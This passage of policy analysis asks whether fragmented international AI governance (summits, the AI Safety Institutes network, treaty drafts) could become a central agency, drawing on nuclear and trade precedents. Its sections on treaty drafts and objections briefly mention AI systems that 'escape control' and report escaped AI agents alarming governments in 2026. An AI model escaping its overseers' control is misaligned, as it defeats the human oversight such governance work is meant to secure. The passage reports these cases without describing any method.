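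The only hint of something more is in a passage about sharing information on serious cyber and AI control incidents. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". This is more cautious than the Call. The passage doesn't mention testing or verification, and it leaves open whether any mechanism is needed.

The lists of signatories changed within a day:

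- **Governments on the first list:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).
- **Governments on the Dutch list the next day:** the same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies on both lists:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI is on the Canadian list only.
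- **Civil society groups on the Canadian list:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.
- **Notable absences:** the United States, China, Google and Meta.

The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign the declaration (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak.

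The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas where participants saw an urgent need for results, while the Canadian version leaves the word out. The omission may be only an editing slip, but an agency would depend on verification more than on any other task.

A week after Paris, the United States and nine other countries signed a San Francisco Declaration on keeping sensitive AI technology from unauthorized transfer or misuse, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Six of the ten signatories belong to the Network, compared with four members on the Dutch list for Paris, so more members were willing to sign a text on guarding technology than one on testing it together. Canada was the only member on the first list of both texts, although France joined the Call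 two days after its launch.

### How far the Network has come toward an agency

The five-part scale from the first section shows how much the existing bodies would have to change.

| Property | The Network | The summits | The institution in the Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | No treaty | Declarations that any government can drop | Not settled |
| Staff and budget | Members' own staff; one institute coordinates | The host's staff and money | Not settled |
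| Power to bind members | Guidance only | Voluntary promises | Would set standards; their force is open |
| Power to inspect | None | None | Would "enable" verification |
| Breadth of membership | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Broader; China joined the Bletchley declaration | Addressed to all UN members |

Supporters of the gradual view can fairly reply that low scores are normal at this stage, since GATT took decades to become an organization and the Network is only two years old. But two years is long enough to look for movement, and there has been little on these five properties. The Network still has the ten members it started with. It has gained a coordinator and a guidance document, which are useful but don't give it a mandate or a budget.

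Governments are also looking for ways to cooperate outside the Network. On 12 November 2026, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) committed Britain and Norway to explore working together on AI, including by sharing best practices in testing. The statement creates no legal obligations. Norway, which is still outside the Network, had led the Call for an international institution seven weeks earlier.

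The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, a change that is harder to interpret. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that the British institute described it as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, especially methods of testing and evaluation. Sceptics can say that the members gave up the one purpose that would justify an agency with real powers.

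The reply is that a body devoted to measurement is easier for changing governments to accept. The United States remained a member, although there is no evidence that the new name was the reason. Verification also depends on good measurement, whatever the body is called. These points are a good answer to the worry that the Network will collapse, but they are a weaker argument that it can grow into an agency, because the Network now presents its work largely as a way to build trust and help people adopt AI. That purpose could well lead to a standards organization that saves companies from repeating tests, but it gives governments much less reason to let inspectors into a laboratory.

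China's absence from the Network matters least for standards, because the Network publishes its work and a Chinese developer could use the methods without its government joining. It matters more for verification between rivals, since neither side would trust results from a body that only the other side had joined. Supporters can point to Bletchley as evidence that China will sign a common text, but that text was a statement of principle, and the Network has not added a new member since.

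The weakest step in the argument is the move from common methods to a permanent staff. There is good evidence that joint testing creates demand for rules, but almost none so far that it creates demand for an office. The repository promised in Paris is the closest thing to a test. Somebody will have to host it, check what goes in and keep the formats consistent as models change, and the declaration does not assign this work. If the signatories pay for a common office to do it, that will be the first real evidence for the gradual view. The pattern of the past two years will continue if one national institute does it as a favor instead, as Britain has done in coordinating the Network.

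## The case for having a treaty ready before an AI crisis

The gradual route to an agency needs governments to pay for a common office in ordinary times, and so far they have not done so. Some writers think governments will accept real limits on AI only after a serious scare, and that this willingness will fade within months. On this view, officials will then use a text that already exists because they will have no time to write one, so the useful work now is to draft a treaty.

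Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for having a treaty ready before a crisis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but write that once world leaders are mobilized, "it is essential to have prepared measures for negotiation and rapid adoption".

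### Policy windows

The idea comes from the study of domestic politics. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, and published his account, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, in 1984.

Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as needing action, often because of a disaster or a bad statistic. In the policy stream, specialists in universities, agencies and lobby groups work out solutions, whether or not anyone wants them yet. The political stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organized interests. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change lets advocates join all three. It closes when attention moves on, when officials feel they have dealt with the matter, or when the people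 who cared about it leave office.

Treaty drafters rely on Kingdon's point that a solution has to exist before a policy window opens. They say less about his finding that proposals usually need years of "softening up", in which specialists argue over them and officials get used to them. A treaty that officials first read during an emergency will not have gone through that stage.

He was also writing about a single government. A treaty requires windows to open in several countries at once, and an event that frightens one government may look like an opportunity to its rival. Still, drafting a treaty after the event is slow. Governments began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement well into the COVID-19 pandemic and took more than three years to adopt it.

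### The Chernobyl precedent

The best historical support for preparing early comes from nuclear accidents. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of papers by nuclear lawyers from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, reports that governments worked through the IAEA in the mid-1960s on a treaty about emergency assistance and gave it up as unattainable. Interest revived after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, and the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States wanted a group to prepare a convention. But the prevailing view was that this would take too long, so the IAEA should first develop advisory texts, which might later serve as the basis for a treaty.

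In a 1982 IAEA survey, 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside help with a major radiation accident, according to GAO (1985), the audit office of the US Congress.

Two advisory texts followed. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered matters such as who directs a foreign rescue team, who pays for it and who is liable for any damage it causes. Using them did not oblige any state to request or give help. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) set out when a state should warn its neighbors of a release of radioactive material and what it should tell them. Experts from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, attended the meeting that produced the second text.

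Some European neighbors had bilateral agreements of this kind, but many countries that could have benefited had none. *Information exchange and mutual emergency assistance* (Collins, Emmerson and Phuong 1986), an article by three IAEA officials, attributes this partly to a common attitude that guidance is good to have but will probably never be needed, and says the guidance tended to end up on dusty shelves.

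The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Collins and colleagues recount that on 21 May the IAEA's Board asked for government experts to draft two agreements, one on notification and one on assistance, taking the two sets of guidelines into account. The experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 8 August, and a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the accident. The notification convention came into force on 27 October and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987.

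The entry rules helped, because each convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect 30 days after the third consented. A state could also declare that it would apply a convention provisionally before being bound by it. The notification convention now has 136 parties, including four international organizations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

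So the dates support the argument, although the guidelines gave negotiators a starting point, not a finished treaty. The assistance convention covers nearly the same subjects as the 1984 guidelines, from contact points and confidentiality to immunities for foreign staff, but the negotiators changed some of the terms. Under the guidelines, the state in need would reimburse its helpers unless they agreed otherwise. The negotiators reversed that default and made help free, as B. Moser reads the convention in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA collection. They also extended the duty to notify from neighboring states to any state that an accident might affect.

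They left out a good deal:

- **Weapons.** The duty to notify covers military reactors, but states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons or weapons tests. India objected to this omission when it signed.
- **Compulsory settlement of disputes.** A state can opt out of arbitration and of the International Court of Justice, and several did so when they signed.
- **Safety itself.** Neither convention regulates how a country builds or runs a reactor. The special session that adopted them agreed that each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear program, according to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1986* (1987).

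Countries adopted a treaty on reactor safety only in June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. It covers civil power plants on land, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports every three years rather than on penalties.

The delay on safety weakens the case for drafting in advance, because texts on safety were ready too. Before the accident, the IAEA had prepared five codes and 55 guides on the safety of nuclear power plants. Governments could have made the codes binding in 1986, but they chose to update them and keep them voluntary. After the same accident, they turned the prepared texts on reporting accidents and lending equipment into law, but not the ones that would have constrained their own industries. A ready draft seems to speed up what governments are already willing to accept, and there is little sign here that it makes them accept more.

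The IAEA was also nearly thirty years old by then, with a board that could order a draft, lawyers to help write it and an office to receive the notifications. An AI treaty that had to create its own agency would be a larger undertaking than the conventions, which gave new tasks to an existing one.

### What the AI drafts contain

Researchers have been drafting AI treaties since at least 2023. Most would regulate a model according to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which is a rough guide to its abilities. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold for regulation ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

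The table compares their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the MIRI draft and an idea Singapore raised at the UN in September 2026. A state can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another state of cheating.

| Clause | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI draft | Singapore's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above a level that safety institutes set; development pauses if they find the risk unacceptable | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed between 10²² and 10²⁴ | "Clear limits" on autonomous systems, not yet defined |
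| Central body | A network of national safety institutes, perhaps with an international inspectorate | A council of the United States and China, and a technical body under a director-general | Possibly an institution with some functions of the ITU or IAEA |
| Verification | Records of chip sales, remote monitoring, routine or challenge inspections | Chips in monitored facilities, resident inspectors, challenge inspections, national intelligence | Testing before deployment; no method for checking states |
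| Entry into force | No rule proposed; the United States and China would have to join | Depends on the United States and China; earlier, milder stages could come first | Not settled |

The MIRI draft is by far the most detailed. It would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at their full rated speed would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, so small owners could keep their machines without posing much danger. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, on the reasoning that a cap on computing power alone would become less effective as methods improved.

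The treaty would create a full central agency. Its technical body would approve training methods, test models and track chips, and in an emergency the body's head could immediately change the compute limits for thirty days. But the United States and China would keep control. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, and training runs in the middle band would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed, so the two governments could rewrite the treaty for every other member. Scher and colleagues say that the council could grow, and that they have centralized "only those few functions which must be centralized".

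Scholefield and colleagues would leave more to national institutes and make states responsible for carrying out a pause. They don't explain what happens if the American and Chinese testers disagree about the same model, which is when an authority above both would matter most.

The more recent proposals, from governments and the UN, are much less detailed. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that states should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Türkiye's president also called for a common legal framework that week, and in November Guterres asked for a framework within a year.

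A framework convention suits governments that agree on a direction but not yet on details. The risk is that they never adopt the later protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two legal scholars whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest listing the intended protocols in the convention, with dates for negotiating them.

Balakrishnan also said it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Singapore is among the governments most interested in new AI institutions, but it has ruled out a halt, which is the main purpose of the most complete draft treaty available.

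### Institutions that wait for their treaty

A draft treaty has no staff, but governments can sign a treaty and let an organization begin work before it binds anyone. The leading example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996 and cannot come into force until 44 named states have ratified it. In 2024 nine of those ratifications were still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, Russia had withdrawn its ratification, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed.

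The signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna in November 1996, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. The commission's staff run a worldwide network of about 300 stations that monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive traces. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

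An AI version could keep a register of large chip clusters, develop ways of checking what chips are doing and train inspectors, all before any limits took effect. If a crisis then changed governments' minds, they would have an institution ready to start verifying limits, which would be much more valuable than a document alone. Such an institution would also need far more agreement at the start. The United States and China both signed the test ban in its first year, but neither has signed anything similar on AI.

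The test ban and the Chernobyl conventions also show how much depends on which states must join before a treaty takes effect. One Chernobyl convention needed any three states and took effect in a month, while the test ban needs 44 named states, each of which has been able to block it for three decades. The choice is awkward for AI drafters because a treaty that took effect without the United States and China would miss most frontier developers, and one that waited for both might never take effect.

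Provisional application partly solves the problem. States that are ready apply the treaty among themselves while the others decide, much as GATT's members did for 47 years. It works best for duties that are useful even in a small group, such as warning each other of incidents. It works less well for a cap on training, because states that accept the cap early fall behind those that don't.

Some proposals would have governments agree now on duties that begin only when AI reaches a certain level of capability. Such a trigger is appealing because a promise about the future requires little of governments today, and because they could settle the terms before anyone knew which country's model would activate it. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models proposes a mild form of this, in which states would meet once models cross certain thresholds.

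The difficulty is measuring what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing it afterwards comes late if the model is already dangerous, and the country that owns it will have strong reason to dispute the result. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, proposes working backwards from evidence that would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. If governments agreed on such a trial in advance, it would be harder, though not impossible, for them to dispute the result.

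### Objections

The limits in a draft treaty can become outdated before it is adopted. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would produce a model that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, so a limit that seemed strict when drafted would have become loose. A treaty in force could have a body to revise the limit, but an unadopted draft depends on its drafters to keep it current.

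The MIRI paper gives a further reason not to wait. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control who runs it as well as limit training, which requires far more intrusive checks. The proposed treaty would therefore work best if adopted before the kind of crisis most likely to persuade governments to adopt it. To address this, the paper proposes stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept now.

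A treaty drafted in advance may also not fit the crisis that occurs. The 1985 guidelines dealt with radioactive material crossing a border, which is what happened a year later. With AI, there is no such obvious crisis to prepare for. Balakrishnan named three dangers: systems that escape control, rogue groups that use AI to build weapons, and broad political and economic disruption. The MIRI draft mainly addresses the first. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would reduce the others too, but a government facing mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks would probably want something narrower. They expect that the contents of their draft would in practice be split among several agreements, and separate modules would be easier to match to events than a single large text.

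When the escaped AI agents alarmed governments in the summer of 2026, both 2025 drafts were already available. That autumn, governments agreed on a US–China channel for incidents and called for shared incident reports and common testing. This resembled the notification half of the Chernobyl settlement, but without a treaty. One mild episode cannot show how governments would respond to a disaster, but it fits the pattern of 1986, when they took the least demanding measures first.

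Writing a treaty in haste is dangerous because important terms may be left undefined. Moser pointed out in 1989 that the assistance convention never defined "radiological emergency", so it was unclear whether the convention covered harm from nuclear weapons, and he thought it needed an amendment. That gap did little damage, but a similar one in the MIRI draft could do a great deal, because one article permits states, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks and military force against facilities that are building superintelligence. The draft requires "credible evidence" first, and the council reviews each action, but governments would be interpreting those words under extreme pressure. The draft also describes many of its numbers as guesses that need more study.

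Supporters of preparation can answer that haste is a reason to prepare, because governments acting in a hurry will do better with a text that people have criticized for years than with one written that month. This is a reasonable argument, but its strength depends on who did the criticizing. Government experts from East and West had worked through the nuclear guidelines before the accident, so their colleagues were revising a familiar text in 1986, whereas independent researchers wrote both AI drafts. For what Kingdon calls softening up, American and Chinese officials would have to work through a voluntary text together before a crisis. They would most likely begin with a standard form for reporting AI incidents, which their new channel will need anyway.

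## The case that early fragmentation will become permanent

Both routes to an agency, gradual growth and a treaty adopted in a crisis, assume that governments will still be able to rearrange AI governance when they want to. Pessimists doubt this because they expect lock-in, with officials, companies and laws coming to depend on the separate bodies. Fragmentation can last even if nobody thinks it is a good idea, as long as each government would lose something by giving up the arrangements it already uses.

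*Fragmentation and the Future*, a companion article to Cihon and colleagues' paper, forecasts only that fragmentation "will likely persist for now". To argue that it will be permanent, pessimists need a process that makes the arrangement harder to change over time, and there are four candidates.

### What could lock fragmentation in

The first is increasing returns, where each step in one direction makes the next step that way more attractive. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more changes the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage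 point. The mix eventually settles at a ratio that could have been almost anything and that depends largely on the early draws.

Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, and all of them apply to AI testing:

- **Set-up costs.** The institutes that led the Network's joint exercises have already built software for running and grading tests.
- **Learning.** The American and Singaporean teams had to share code to find out why their math scores differed, and they now know what to look for.
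- **Coordination.** The Network's guidance becomes more useful as more evaluators follow it.
- **Expectations.** A company that expects a method to last will design its own tests to match, which helps the method last.

Lock-in happens because old investments still bring benefits, which a newcomer could match only by spending heavily. Pierson thinks it is misleading to call this a problem of sunk costs, as people often do, because to an economist a sunk cost is money that nobody can recover, so it should not affect the next decision. The advantage of old investments shrinks if models change so fast that testers have to rebuild their tools every year.

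A bigger problem for the pessimists is that coordination usually favors a single winner. In one of Pierson's examples, the VHS video format drove Betamax out of the market. Increasing returns could just as well push the testing institutes toward one method and eventually one office. They preserve fragmentation only if the benefits stay within each group, so that a body becomes more valuable to its own members as it grows but no more attractive to outsiders. This is plausible for rival blocs, but much less so for Britain and Singapore.

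Pierson also argues that politics is especially prone to lock-in, partly because people cannot leave a political system as easily as they can leave a bad employer. That reason applies less strongly to states, which can stop attending meetings or paying dues. Pierson names international relations as an area where models of competition may be helpful.

The second candidate is the self-interest of secretariats. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) describes how officials find new work when the old work runs out, and defend their organization when members are dissatisfied with it. UN officials, for instance, helped make peacekeeping a core task, although the UN Charter had not envisaged it. The ITU has gone from setting telegraph rules to running AI for Good and co-hosting the Geneva summit. UNESCO, which has its own AI recommendation, lost its American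 funding in 2011. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) reports that its staff led the response to the budget crisis. Both organizations are good at surviving and finding work, but neither example shows officials blocking an AI agency.

Governments also prefer the forum where they have the most influence. Britain, for instance, hopes to broker a global AI agreement through its G20 presidency rather than through the Network it coordinates. The United States signs some declarations, skips others and deals with China separately. A central agency would take away this freedom to choose, and the powerful states whose support it would need would lose the most.

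The last candidate is national and regional law. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office under the EU law and to the state's emergency services office under the California law. If an international standard set a third threshold and added another reporting office, legislators in both places would have to amend their laws, or companies would have to follow three sets of rules.

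This is probably the strongest of the four mechanisms, because a legislature is harder to sway than a committee of testers. Pierson, drawing on the economic historian Douglass North, also expects lock-in to be strongest where many institutions have adapted to one another. But different laws don't rule out a central body, since ICAO has long tolerated differences among its members' laws.

### Why governments rarely start again

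Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, offer a more general reason to expect little change. They set out the order in which governments consider their options when a new problem arises:

1. **Use** the body that obviously deals with such problems. Governments would take a new virus to the WHO.
2. **Select** among several bodies that could do the job. A North American trade dispute could go to the regional trade pact or to the WTO.
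3. **Change** an existing body by rewriting its basic rules, as EU members have done in successive treaties.
4. **Create** a new body if nothing else will do.

Governments go through the options in this order because they cannot foresee the results of every possible arrangement. They start from what exists and stop at the first option that seems good enough, even if a later one would be better. They therefore rarely create new institutions, and are most likely to do so after a breakdown or a major crisis, such as the Second World War. Creating one can be slow even when the need is obvious. Merchants were calling for an international system to settle trade disputes in the mid-nineteenth century, but the first tribunals of this kind, the Mixed Courts of Egypt, did not open until 1876.

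The book's *Conclusion* (2013) also finds that when governments did not know how unevenly a new arrangement would distribute its benefits, they agreed to it quickly, but later changes were unavoidable and bitterly contested. Governments set up the first AI bodies with little idea of which countries would gain from common tests or incident reports. If the pattern holds, they will bargain much harder over an agency once they know.

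The record on AI only partly fits the sequence. Governments did use existing organizations, including the OECD and UNESCO. But between November 2023 and August 2025 they also started a series of summits, the Network and a UN scientific panel, without first trying to rewrite an existing treaty. Jupille and colleagues could fairly reply that by creation they mean replacing one set of governing rules with another, and that none of the new AI bodies replaced anything. On that definition, though, the sequence explains why agencies are rare better than it explains why small forums multiply.

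Governments move to the next option when the current one falls below some minimum standard, so the sequence does not imply that fragmentation is permanent. The pessimists therefore have to show that governments would still find the network good enough after a serious failure, or would fail to agree on anything better.

### How international organizations end

Many international organizations disappear, which is evidence that lock-in is weaker than the pessimists suggest. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. The study counted only organizations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

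| How it ended | Number | Example or definition |
|---|---|---|
| A successor took over | 61 | The UN refugee agency continued much of the International Refugee Organization's work after 1952 |
| Members dissolved it | 58 | The Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
| It faded away | 48 | More than ten years without activity |
| It merged or another body absorbed it | 40 | Two European space organizations became the European Space Agency in 1975 |
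| Its treaty expired | 4 | The European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |
| Unknown | 6 | |

(The published counts add up to 217, one short of the total.)

Successions and mergers make up 101 of the 218 endings, or 46%. Governments often start again, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that theories of lock-in may overstate how hard it is to replace an organization.

The figures are less encouraging for advocates of a central agency. Only the 40 mergers and absorptions directly combined separate bodies, and they amount to 7% of the organizations in the data. A succession may centralize a field, as the WTO did, or it may change the name and leave the problem unsolved. Attempts at economic cooperation in Central Asia went through five such transformations in about twenty years. The total number of organizations also grew over the long run, because governments founded new ones faster than old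 ones closed.

An organization's age and subject strongly affect whether it survives. The organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within twenty years of their founding. After roughly fifty years, the risk leveled off. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes a stable core of old organizations, with newer ones coming and going around it. Technical and scientific bodies were the least likely to end. Of the 19 that existed in 1914, only two ended during or soon after the First World War, compared with nine of the 12 European regional bodies. When technical organizations did end, they were more often merged into another body or replaced by a successor, because members still needed the work done. AI testing is technical work, but it is also close to national security, and security organizations tend to end without a replacement.

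An organization can also survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organizations that promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. Gray counted an organization as alive in a given year if it was active and its members traded at least as much with each other as their size, distance, language and similar factors would predict. A "zombie" was active, but its members traded less than predicted. A dead organization was inactive or missing from the standard yearbook. Across the period, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

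The measure is rough, since trade can fall short for reasons unrelated to the organization. Still, the large share of zombies strengthens the pessimists' case more than the death rates weaken it. Fragmentation can persist because nobody bothers to close a body that has stopped being useful. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recounts in another article that the commissions governing traffic on the Elbe and the Oder never met again after Germany withdrew in 1936, but nobody formally dissolved them.

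Losing a member does not usually end an organization either. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that one withdrawal in six was followed by the organization's death, and they argue that a single departure is unlikely to be the cause.

AI bodies have no trade figure, but in a policy brief for the UN University, Gray suggests the simpler check of comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its past record. By that check, the AI summits seem to be slowing down, since the gaps between them keep growing, and the Network seems to be moving from joint tests to written guidance.

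### Whether the AI bodies have much to defend

All these figures describe formal organizations, and most AI bodies would not qualify for the data. The Network and the summits have no permanent secretariat. The US–China channel has only two members. The UN panel is an offshoot of another organization. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excludes offshoots and notes that they died at a significantly higher rate than other organizations between 1981 and 1992. The OECD, the ITU, UNESCO and the Council of Europe do qualify, but AI is a side task that each could lose without dying.

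The main reply to the pessimists is that institutions become locked in only when there is something to protect, such as jobs, budgets or treaty rights, and the newest AI bodies have very little of this. A government that wanted to replace the Network would not have to deal with a staff union or a pension fund, or get every member to amend a treaty.

Debre and Dijkstra provide the best evidence for this reply. They examined 150 organizations between 1815 and 2014, most of them drawn at random from a list of 534. By the end of that period, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by successors and nine had been absorbed into other organizations. They then estimated how each organization's features affected its yearly risk of death or replacement.

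A large staff was the clearest protection against death. Organizations with more than 50 staff had between a tenth and a quarter of the yearly risk of death that smaller ones had. The model's coefficient *b* for large staff, which multiplies the yearly risk by *e*ᵇ, was −2.22 since 1945 and −1.46 over the two centuries. Only four large organizations in the sample died. One was the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which worked on computing and lost out to UNESCO as the field changed rapidly.

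Replacement followed a different pattern. Organizations with a substantial bureaucracy or strong powers, such as means of settling disputes, had less than a fifth of the replacement risk of weakly institutionalized ones (*b* = −1.68). Staff size had no clear effect. Officials may not mind a successor that will employ them, and they often help to set it up. So there is good evidence that secretariats will resist when members want to close an organization, but little that they will resist when members want to replace it with a better one.

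These results favor the view that governments could easily replace today's thin AI bodies. They don't establish that a central agency could easily absorb them, because nine absorptions were too few to analyze. Staff numbers were also missing for a third of the sample, mostly for organizations that had ended. And governments probably give large staffs to the organizations they already value, so staff size may not be why those organizations survive.

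Dijkstra and Debre's later study of all 534 organizations supports the same conclusion. They found that 10% of major organizations had ended without a successor or a merger, compared with 33% of minor ones. They counted an organization as major if it had many members, strong institutions or a large staff.

The point therefore depends on how much staff and money the AI bodies have now, and how fast these grow.

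| Body | Present position | Figure that would show lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | No common fund; members lend staff and Britain coordinates | Permanent posts that members pay for jointly |
| AI summits | Each host pays; Switzerland expects to spend about six million francs | Staff who stay on from one summit to the next |
| UN scientific panel | A General Assembly mandate, with no treaty of its own | Size of its support staff, and whether regular UN dues or donations pay for it |
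| OECD, ITU and UNESCO | Permanent staffs far above 50 | Posts and income that depend on AI work |
| National testing institutes | Their own governments pay for them | Staff and money that those governments would be willing to transfer |

Total staff would be a misleading figure for the older organizations. The OECD could easily give up AI if only a handful of its officials worked on it, but not if a whole department and its donors depended on it. The 50-person threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since Debre and Dijkstra chose it partly because it was near the middle of their sample. But a joint AI office that grew from five permanent posts to a hundred would move from the fragile group to the durable one, and governments would then find it much harder to close.

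The national institutes are the most serious problem for the reply. The Network owns almost nothing, which makes it look easy to absorb. The testers, software and working relations with companies belong to its members, above all Britain and Singapore. An agency that took over the Network would get only a guidance document and a meeting schedule. To test models, it would have to persuade governments to hand over part of their institutes, or pay to build the same capacity itself.

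## The case for keeping a network and centralizing only some tasks

Some researchers would keep the network, leave testing with the national institutes, and connect the network's parts better. They would create a central body only for a task that separate bodies do badly. They argue that governments are unlikely to build a full agency and can manage without one.

### Why an agency is unlikely

The first claim draws on research about regime complexes. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) found that these complexes are full of legal inconsistencies because negotiators in one regime rarely coordinate closely with those in another.

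Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, asked why governments sometimes create one comprehensive regime and sometimes several loosely connected ones. They expect a comprehensive regime when nearly all the most powerful states have similar interests across the subject. Those interests differed on climate, and by 2010 climate governance included a UN convention, a 17-member forum of major economies, several World Bank funds and a growing number of bilateral deals with China.

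AI looks more like climate than like trade in this respect. Roberts, Hine and colleagues argue in *Global AI governance* (2024) that governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, so they distrust each other's motives for regulating it. They also point out that the IAEA gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, eleven years after its founding, and that it was helped by wide agreement that nuclear weapons threatened human survival. Governments had no such agreement about AI in 2024. More of them take the danger seriously now, as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models shows, but neither the United States nor China signed it.

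Roberts and colleagues are less convincing when they say that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. The supply chain for advanced AI chips is highly concentrated, which is why so many treaty drafts rely on counting chips.

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), a lecture with the same title as the paper, Keohane conceded that an optimal comprehensive regime would be better. But he said a regime complex was the best that governments could do "under present political circumstances". If higher stakes aligned the great powers' interests, the same theory would predict more centralization.

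### Six trade-offs

Whether governments need an agency depends on what they would gain and lose by creating one. Cihon and colleagues compare the two arrangements on six points.

A central body would be more efficient than a network. Separate organizations duplicate work, and in AI they compete for the same scarce machine-learning experts. Poorer countries and civil society groups cannot afford to attend every organization's meetings.

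Political power is another argument for centralization. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. But the WTO had American support, so its influence may come partly from American power.

One argument against an agency is that it would be slow to create and brittle. New institutions take especially long to negotiate when a few states hold most of the technology and companies know more than governments, as is the case with AI. Once an agency exists, lobbyists can concentrate on it. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic. But a network has a similar weakness, because large companies and powerful states can afford to send people to every forum.

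Strict rules and wide membership are hard to combine in one body. A network lets a reluctant power join the parts it can accept. Cihon and colleagues mention the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a climate club led by the United States, which some credit with winning voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Keohane and Victor, however, thought the club never reached its potential, partly because some officials in Washington opposed any effort to limit warming.

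Forum shopping can help or hurt. Rich countries moved intellectual property talks from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. But campaigners against landmines left a slow forum for a new one and obtained a treaty banning the weapons.

Policy coordination is usually easier within one organization, but separate organizations can also coordinate. Several have cut greenhouse gas emissions in their own fields, often because members of the UN climate convention asked them to. Coordination between organizations can be slow, though, as it was in the GATT years.

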